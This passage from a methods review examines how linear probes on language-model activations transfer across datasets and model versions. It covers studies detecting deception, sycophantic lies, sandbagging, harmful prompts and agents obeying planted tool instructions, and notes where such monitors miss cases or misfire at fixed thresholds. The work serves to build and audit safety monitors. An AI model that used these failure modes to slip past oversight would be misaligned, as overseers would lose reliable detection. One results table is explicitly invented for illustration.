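The high refit scores on HaluEval also call for caution. GPT-2 reached 0.98 there but only about 0.6 on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Such a small model is unlikely to detect hallucinations almost perfectly when it can barely distinguish right science answers from wrong ones. The refitted probe may be picking up a difference in how hallucinated and correct answers are written.

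### Orthogonal directions and a general truth direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar failures. They argue that language models have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled. In their experiments, three language models answered questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, and another language model labelled the answers correct or incorrect. Probes fitted on one dataset transferred well between closely related datasets, such as the trivia collections, but mostly poorly between others. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

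A cosine below 0.5 is a loose definition of "near-orthogonal". In the main model's 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. In the earlier Gaussian example, where a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.998, a reused probe whose cosine with the refitted one is 0.5 would still reach 0.92.

They also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that different tasks used mostly different activation dimensions. But sparse fitting exaggerates such differences. When several dimensions carry nearly the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep only one of them, and which one can depend on small differences between datasets.

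Three further experiments bear more directly on whether the tasks share a direction:

- A probe fitted on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a refitted probe. This is evidence against a strong common feature, although the example above shows that a common feature can exist and still be diluted in a fit on a few datasets.
- Azizian and colleagues then took the six fitted probes and used labels from the seventh task to find their best weighted combination. It also fell short of a refitted probe. They read this as direct evidence of orthogonality, but the common-feature example behaves the same way. The best combination of six probes there reaches 0.91 on a seventh dataset, compared with almost 1 for a refit, because every source probe brings its own dataset's feature along.
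- A probe fitted on all seven tasks together came only slightly short of the task-specific ones. One linear probe can therefore do nearly all of the work, which makes "irreconcilable" too strong.

The sum of the seven separately fitted probes worked about as well as a probe fitted on all the data. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But if the seven probes were identical, their sum would point in the same direction and work equally well, so this result is compatible with both complete overlap and no overlap.

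*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes that failed transfer implies separate representations. Its main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Two further datasets involved lying. In one, the model was sycophantic, changing its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because these violated the user's expectation.

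Refitted probes scored above 0.95 in every domain. Probes fitted on any of the five ordinary kinds of statement transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe fitted on the pretend-dishonest data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A single probe fitted on all domains did well on each of them. That fit included every target, so it counts as joint fitting and the result belongs in the second row of the outcome table.

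The labels alone could produce the score of 0.28, even without a second kind of truth. In the pretend-dishonest data, "honest" always means that the statement is false. A probe could therefore score perfectly there by detecting literal truth and reversing the sign, and it would then rank ordinary statements backwards, like the reversed probes in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. The joint probe doesn't simply detect literal truth either, because it has to rank true statements higher in ordinary contexts and lower after an instruction to be dishonest. The activations must therefore represent the true-false difference differently in the two contexts.

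Another experiment in the same study provides the strongest argument against relying on cosines. The researchers fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new one on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction separated true from false with 85% to 100% accuracy depending on the domain, and the next four also did well across domains. These five directions are at right angles to each other by construction, so two probes can have a cosine of exactly zero and both be general. If the fits on two tasks happened to select different directions from this set, their low cosine wouldn't indicate whether the tasks share a direction.

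After removing further directions shared by some or all domains, the researchers could still fit probes that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. They conclude that general, partly shared and domain-specific directions coexist. The good transfer among the five ordinary kinds of statement supports the claim that some directions are shared. The evidence for a direction that also covers sycophancy is weaker, because it comes from probes fitted on data that included sycophancy, and the direction they found could be a sum of separate directions.

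The paper itself raises this possibility. When the researchers added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, most domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers, while the general one reduced it. One explanation they offer is that a probe can build a general direction by combining domain-specific ones, but only the domain-specific directions affect the model's output.

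The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that a probe can fail on a kind of input missing from its fit, and both could fit a single probe that did well, or nearly so, on everything in the pool. They tested different things, though. Azizian and colleagues probed the correctness of answers a model had generated, while the five ordinary kinds of statement in the other study were already labeled. There is good evidence that related statements and questions share some common component, but it is still unclear whether that component is strong enough to find without examples from the target.

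### Restricting the probe to part of the activations

If a shared direction exists but the source fit gives it too little weight, limiting what the probe can read might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The source was a set of role-playing scenarios in which the model either lied or told the truth, and the targets included reports about insider trading and cases of sandbagging. Their method has four steps:

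1. Standardise the source activations and find their 100 principal components.
2. Choose a subset of these components.
3. Fit a logistic probe on the source, using only the chosen components.
4. Apply the probe to target activations, with the source's standardisation and components unchanged.

Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search to see how well any subset of components could do. The search repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, and they scored each search on target examples it had not used. The probe's weights still came entirely from the source, but choosing components with target labels was a partial refit.

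The researchers also tried a method that uses no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in each of two runs.

| Probe | Use of target labels | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
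|---|---|---|---|
| Source-fitted, all activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-fitted, 19 components chosen from descriptions | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-fitted, components chosen by greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Refitted on the target, 100 components | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The figures are 76% and 21% when measured against the refitted probe. On a third target, the original probe already scored 0.874, and all the sensible ways of choosing components performed about equally well.

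The greedy search found a usable direction that the ordinary source fit did not select. With the right 14 or 15 components, weights fitted on source labels performed nearly as well as a refit. Finding those components without target labels is harder. Choosing the components with the most variance did far worse than the greedy search on both datasets in the table, and choosing those with the largest weights in the source probe did no better than using all the activations. On sandbagging, the components that mattered most to a target-fitted probe transferred worse than chance when their weights were fitted on the source data. This can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs, so that the source weight points the wrong way.

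Restricting a probe to dimensions chosen using source labels can still help in other settings. When Cho and colleagues limited a TruthfulQA probe on Qwen2-7B from 3,584 dimensions to the five that varied most closely with the labels, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. The original probe may therefore have failed partly because it fit noise in the remaining dimensions, as in the regression example. The success of the descriptions is more surprising, but it comes from one language model, one layer and one source dataset, and the effect was large on only one target.

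### What a refitted probe shows by itself

In all these comparisons, a high refit score safely indicates that the target activations contain the answer. But as Kutluozen and colleagues warn, a wide enough network with random weights also allows an accurate linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. Each random unit computes a nonlinear function of the input, and the probe computes the answer as a weighted sum of these functions.

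The classical theorem behind this warning doesn't give the width a network needs. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, an untrained network with about 100 units was wide enough for a nearly perfect linear readout of them, as good as the one from a network trained to report them.

Real image networks are less extreme. DINOv3 produces 768 features, and a probe on its summary features recovered the positions of the drawn figures with an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for a network with random weights. Part of this difference came from a fixed regularisation penalty that disadvantaged the random network. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66. Even in the trained network, the positions accounted for only 18% of the variance of the features.

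Kutluozen and colleagues proposed transfer between the two drawing styles as one way to distinguish learned structure from a rich set of random features. The table gives the average correlation between true positions and those predicted from features averaged over the picture.

| Network | Fitted and tested in one style | Fitted in one style, tested in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
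| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The trained network scores about 0.4 higher than the random one in both columns, which the researchers take as evidence that training produced position directions that do not depend on style. The strongest support comes from the positions of small animals, where the average transfer correlation is 0.76 in the trained network and about zero or below in the random one. But changing the style lowered the two networks' scores by about the same amount in absolute terms, 0.26 and 0.28, so the readout still depended on style after training.

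Correlation also does not reflect errors of scale. Even with each style's features centred separately, R² on the new style fell as low as −58.8 without further correction. After rescaling the predictions on half of the target scenes, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other for the trained network, and at most 0.02 for the random one. In the simulation, very wide random networks generalised almost as well as trained ones. Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence of learned structure than a refit, but it is not proof.

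### From the last layer to earlier ones

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the difference between refitting and reuse some years ago, under other names. The last layer of a standard classifier is a linear readout of the features below it. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022) and Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) retrained only this readout on target data and found that it then generalised well. The network had learned useful features, but the original readout had weighted them badly.

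Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, asked whether the last layer was the right place to refit. They fitted linear classifiers at every layer, once on target images (which they call "few-shot") and once on source images only ("zero-shot"). One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which most pictures show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, using a ResNet.

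| Features read by the linear classifier | Refitted on target images | Fitted on source images |
|---|---|---|
| Last features before the network's own classifier | 93.9% | 79.4% |
| Features one layer earlier | 94.0% | 86.7% |

The refit scores are almost identical, so they alone give no reason to prefer either layer. The source-fitted scores show that the earlier layer halves the transfer gap, from 14.5 points to 7.3. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, using the best earlier layer instead of the last features raised the source-fitted score from 56% to 82%.

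Uselis and Oh used labelled target images to choose the layer and other settings, even in the zero-shot tests. Their probes are therefore source-fitted with a target-chosen layer, and strict reuse might have gained less. They suggest that later layers are more sensitive to the shift. In CelebA, test examples from rare groups lay further from the corresponding fitting examples in the last-layer features than in earlier ones.

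Refit scores sometimes also differ between layers. On a set of coloured digits, refitting at the best earlier layer of a ResNet gave accuracy 16.8 points higher than refitting at the last layer, while for a vision transformer the gain was only 1.1 points. A low refit score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the information.

### When the network changes

The same three-way comparison applies when the inputs stay the same but the network is replaced by a new version. Reuse then means applying the old network's probe to the new network's activations, and refitting means fitting a new probe on those activations. Joint fitting would mean fitting one probe on pooled activations from both versions.

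In the tests by Tsatsos described earlier, base-model probes kept nearly the same AUROC on successor models, partly because small rotations have little effect. Rotation alone would have left the reused probes with 82% to 86% of the distilled models' class separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos attributes the difference to the safe-unsafe direction having turned partly towards directions along which the prompts hardly vary, since turning that way has little effect on the scores.

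Distillation also rotated 38 comparison directions by similar amounts, though these were built from labels unrelated to safety. The rotation therefore looks like a general drift of the activations rather than a change specific to harmfulness. The size of the rotation did not predict how much accuracy a probe lost, so measuring the angle cannot replace scoring the reused probe.

These results fall in the first row of the outcome table, where a shared shortcut is the alternative explanation. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the original prompt set, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On the second set, their advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model family, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Part of the signal the probes still detected after the upgrade was probably how dangerous a prompt sounds.

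Probes seem to transfer better between models with shared ancestry. When Cho and colleagues moved correctness probes between separately trained networks, the results were much worse. A GPT-2 probe had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, where a refitted probe reached 0.68, and transfer in the opposite direction was at chance. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from different starting points to use the same coordinates, even if both represent correctness, whereas a distilled or instruction-tuned model inherits the coordinates of its base.

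After a model is upgraded, a probe can perform as well as before on familiar inputs but transfer less well to others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base models with their post-trained chat versions, fitting separate probes in each. In the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, probes fitted on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the scores were 0.59 and 0.62. A probe fitted on sycophantic lies still detected them easily in the 70B chat model, so the signal remained after post-training, but the direction for sycophancy had moved further from the one for ordinary truth. A developer who tested a monitor on new kinds of input before an upgrade therefore has to repeat those tests afterwards, even if the monitor's score on its original data has not changed.

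## What a study should report

Reuse, refit and joint-fit scores support different conclusions, so each claim about a probe needs its own tests. The table lists four claims that papers often make about probes, the tests each one requires, and what can go wrong without them.

| Claim | Tests required | Risk if a test is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The information is linearly readable here" | Refit on the target, plus a floor such as a text-only classifier refitted on the same data | The probe may read only the wording |
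| "The same direction carries it in both" | Reuse, refit and joint fitting | Two accurate probes may use different directions |
| "This monitor will work on new inputs" | Strict reuse at a fixed threshold, error rates for both classes, and a text-only baseline reused in the same way | A good ranking may come with a useless threshold |
| "The representation changed between conditions" | One frozen probe scored in every condition, beside probes refitted in each | The refitted probes may differ even if the activations barely do |

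A probe fitted jointly on several datasets may only add up a separate direction for each one. The claim that the datasets share the same direction is therefore stronger if a probe fitted on several datasets other than the target also works on the target.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out a similar scheme for monitors of AI agents, with three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" requires a frozen probe that ranks held-out examples well. "Restricted predictive value" also requires the probe to beat a competitive classifier given the same visible information at the same moment. "Alarm-policy validity" further requires a threshold fixed on independent data, the error rates at that threshold, enough positive cases, and checks that the calibration data resemble deployment.

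None of the four settings that Gao audited reached the top level. In one, probes were used to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At thresholds meant to give a 10% rate, the two main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao labels the test as having insufficient support because it had fewer than the 40 positive cases required in advance.

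### Current practice

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey et al.) surveyed 16 probing papers from 2024 onwards, mostly about whether a model's answers are correct. Three had no out-of-distribution test. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets, which makes their results hard to compare.

The survey distinguishes three types of shift: leaving one dataset out, fitting on a single dataset from the same task, and fitting only on other tasks. According to its text, 54% of papers tested only one type, but in its detailed list six of 13 did, or 46%. The other seven tested two types, which would account for the 54%. No paper tested all three.

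Many papers also lacked a strong baseline. According to the survey, 61% omitted a supervised one (a simple probe on a middle layer) and 46% omitted an unsupervised one (the model's own token probabilities). In the detailed list, seven papers proposed a method that beat every baseline it was compared with on new data, but none of the seven included both strong baselines, so some of the methods might have lost to a baseline that was left out.

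### Published recommendations

Stacey and colleagues recommend both of these baselines, along with tests on near and distant shifts and on short and long answers. They also ask researchers to reuse test sets from earlier work and to publish more negative results.

Jayabahu makes five recommendations:

- Fit truth probes on compliant and deceptive examples together when labelled deceptive examples exist.
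- Score one frozen direction across conditions and report it beside refitted probes.
- Vary the symbols that express the answer, so that a probe cannot read the symbol instead of the meaning.
- Report how reliably the model behaves as intended, separately for each true answer, and compare ways of inducing deception only between models that behave alike.
- Choose token positions that match across chat formats, and give the uncertainty of every score.

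Kutluozen and colleagues recommend three measurements in addition to probe accuracy. The first is transfer across conditions. The second is reverse predictivity, in which a linear regression predicts the activations from the factors of interest. Its R² is the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain. For r independent factors, this share cannot exceed the share in the r largest principal components, so they report it relative to that maximum. In one of their two drawing styles, the figures' positions explained 21% of the variance in DINOv3's summary features, out of a possible 61%. That is 35% of the maximum, compared with 5% for a network with random weights. The third measurement tests whether the explained variance lies in the directions along which the activations vary most.

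Jayabahu, like Kutluozen and colleagues, regards a high refit score as insufficient and wants to see whether a fitted direction transfers. Jayabahu worries that the probe reads the wrong one of two aliased labels. Reverse predictivity can't detect this, because labels with the same values on every example explain the same share of variance. Kutluozen and colleagues worry instead that the probe reads a minor part of the activations, which joint fitting can't detect, because a probe can be perfect even if the information it reads accounts for little of the variance.

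The advice to reuse existing test sets also conflicts somewhat with Jayabahu's approach. Shared datasets make papers comparable. But if two candidate labels agree on every example in a shared dataset, only a purpose-built dataset can show which one the probe reads, so a study may need both kinds.

### A minimum report

Six items would let a reader check most claims about a reused probe:

- **What stayed frozen.** This includes the standardisation as well as the direction and threshold. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of probes that predict when a robot-control model will fail, stores the normalisation statistics with the probe. It also discloses that the recorded fit treated the last 20 steps before a failure as positive, while the plotted evaluation used the last 15.
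- **Which target data the researcher used, and for what.** The entry should give the number of examples, whether they had labels, and which part of the probe they changed. If the answer is "none", the study should state that.
- **How the researcher chose the layer, token position and penalty.** Readers also need the number of alternatives tried and the data used to compare them.
- **Every source-target pair.** Averages can hide reversals. In the leave-one-out tests by David and colleagues, more flexible probes did better overall, but on one dataset of attacks on agents, a linear probe caught the most and one of the flexible designs the fewest.
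- **Sample sizes.** The report should count positives and negatives separately for each dataset, as well as the number of independent cases they come from.
- **AUROC and results at a fixed threshold.** The report should also give the rule that set the threshold.

A study should report its number of independent cases because several examples can belong to one task. Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps raises at least one false alarm in 40% of ten-step tasks, if the errors are independent.

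A low false-positive rate also takes many independent negatives to establish. Suppose a developer wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among m negatives. The threshold is too low if all m scores fall below the level that 5% of negatives exceed, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. To keep this probability below 5%, the developer needs at least 59 negatives. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the developer needs at least 299.

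Reporting AUROC alone can hide a failure even when the inputs don't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept harmful-prompt probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the language model. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

The threshold rule reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and readers may not share it. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless prompt that is hard to tell from an attack.

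Simple baselines can serve as the floor for a probe's performance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions that have the same statistics as the fitted ones.

A study that compares two probes, such as a frozen and a refitted one, should also report how often they classify the same example differently. Two probes that are each 90% accurate can differ on up to 20% of examples. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which tests how batch size and numerical precision affect probes, found that changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed classifications by a factor of two to nine.

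### Uncertainty with few datasets

A confidence interval should reflect what would vary if someone repeated the study. If the claim is about new kinds of input, the main source of variation is the choice of target datasets, and resampling individual examples leaves it out.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from survey sampling for the size of this effect. When examples come in groups of n and the correlation between two examples in the same group is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent examples by a factor of

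1 + ρ(n − 1)

Suppose a probe averages 80% accuracy on three datasets of 1,000 examples each, and its accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Then ρ is 0.05 and the factor is 51, so the 3,000 examples are worth only 59 independent ones.

| Test data | Total examples | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 datasets of 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 3 datasets of 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
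| 30 datasets of 100 | 3,000 | 504 |

Resampling the 3,000 examples individually would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. Allowing for the variation between datasets widens it to ±10 points if that variation is known exactly. Here it has to be estimated from three datasets, so the usual t-interval is ±22 points.

The per-dataset results of Stacey and colleagues show what this means in practice. These are the PRR scores of their middle-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B, fitted either on the target dataset or on nine others:

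| Target | Fitted on the target | Target left out | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| XSum | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| PubMedQA | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

The average gap is 0.23, with a 95% t-interval from 0.13 to 0.33, so the six datasets together are good evidence that reuse lowers the score. The three with short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) would not have been enough on their own, because their interval, from −0.08 to 0.43, includes zero. These intervals are approximate because they treat the datasets as a random sample of the inputs of interest, and because the leave-one-out probes share much of their fitting data. Scores also vary between training runs. For SciQ, the leave-one-out score averaged over five runs was 0.51 rather than 0.57.

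A bootstrap should resample whole datasets, just as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related examples. But with three datasets the result is unreliable, because only ten distinct resamples are possible. *GYROval* cites work by Cameron and Miller that puts the minimum at about 50 groups for a related method, which tends to understate the error when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. With four or five datasets, the most informative summary is the full list of scores, with a t-interval as a rough guide.

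A study that reports a source-by-target matrix should still resample by dataset. Five datasets give 20 transfer scores, but these scores are not independent because each dataset affects eight of them.

### An illustrative report

The following report is for an invented probe that flags requests for legal advice. All the numbers are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probe | Logistic regression on the average activation of a message's tokens |
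| Source | 1,000 synthetic English messages, half of them requests for legal advice |
| Frozen for reuse | Layer, pooling rule, standardisation, penalty, direction, intercept and threshold |
| Target data used to adapt the reused probe | None |
| Choice of layer and penalty | Best cross-validated AUROC on the source, from 8 layers and 5 penalties |
| Threshold | Flags 5% of 1,000 further source messages that are not requests |
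| Refitted probes | 1,000 labelled messages per target, same layer, penalty cross-validated on those messages |
| Text-only classifier | Logistic regression on words and word pairs, fitted on the same messages as each probe |
| Test data | 300 requests and 300 other messages per dataset, one per writer, with no writer in the fitting data |

The source row gives results on held-out source messages, so reuse and refitting are the same there.

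| Test data | Text-only AUROC, reused | Probe AUROC, reused | Text-only AUROC, refitted | Probe AUROC, refitted | Other messages flagged | Requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, held out | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 5% | 95% |
| Forum posts | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 7% | 88% |
| Emails | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 3% | 60% |
| Call transcripts | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 33% | 98% |
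| Spanish messages | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 5% | 33% |

The last two columns give results for the reused probe at its source threshold. With 300 messages per class, the sampling error of each percentage is at most about six points.

These results support this claim: "On four new datasets, the unchanged probe separated requests for legal advice from other messages better than a text-only classifier did, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of other messages, it flagged 3% to 33% of them and caught 33% to 98% of requests. Refitted probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.97 on every dataset, so the information was linearly readable in all four."

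It would be an overclaim to report that "the model has a general legal-advice direction that works across languages, and our monitor detects such requests out of distribution with an AUROC of 0.92." The average is correct, but its t-interval over four datasets runs from 0.79 to the maximum of 1, and the average doesn't show that the probe fails in two different ways. On call transcripts, the probe ranks inputs well but the threshold is wrong, so recalibration might help. On Spanish messages, the false-positive rate is on target but the probe misses two-thirds of the requests, and a new threshold can't improve the ranking. The claim about a general direction has no support, because the study includes no joint fit and no probe fitted on several other datasets.

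### When labels or time are short

Researchers often have no labelled target data. Jayabahu acknowledges this problem for joint fitting, since the developer of a monitor may have no confirmed examples of the model deceiving anyone. A study without these labels should make a narrower claim. If several other labelled datasets exist, leaving each one out in turn tests transfer among them, although it can't guarantee transfer to the unlabelled target.

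Scoring a reused probe also takes fewer labels than refitting one. With 100 labelled positives, a researcher can estimate the share the probe detects to within about ten percentage points.

Measuring the false-positive rate requires only negative examples, which are usually easier to find than positive ones. When Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on benign prompts after a model update, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. Their prompts stayed the same while the model changed, so for a new kind of input, a developer would need benign examples of that kind. Measuring how many harmful inputs the probe misses would still require harmful examples.

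If a study has too little data even to set a threshold, it can report that. In one setting, Gao had 23 independent negatives for calibration but needed 29 for a 10% false-positive rate. Gao therefore reported that no valid threshold existed, although a monitor that never raises an alarm would have had a false-positive rate of zero.

Another objection is that full reporting takes too much compute for a method used mainly because it needs little. The experiments by Stacey and colleagues took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They offer a smaller version with three test datasets and two types of shift, and in every setting its scores differ from the full version's by at most 0.09 on average. That is accurate enough to detect a large transfer gap but not to rank probes with similar scores, and they acknowledge that even this version adds work.

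For linear probes, however, most of the effort goes into collecting labels and running the language model. Once the researcher has stored the activations for ten datasets, a full source-by-target matrix takes ten fits and 100 evaluations, each usually quick. Most of the minimum report needs no further computation because it records choices the researcher has already made.

Records take little effort to keep but can be impossible to reconstruct. Jayabahu could not give confidence intervals for the main results because the saved records lacked the exact class counts. The OpenVLA study had logged the activations and failure time for every step, so it could correct the mismatch between 20 and 15 steps without rerunning the robot-control model. Publishing each example's score, label and dataset would let readers calculate AUROC, error rates at any threshold and intervals across datasets.
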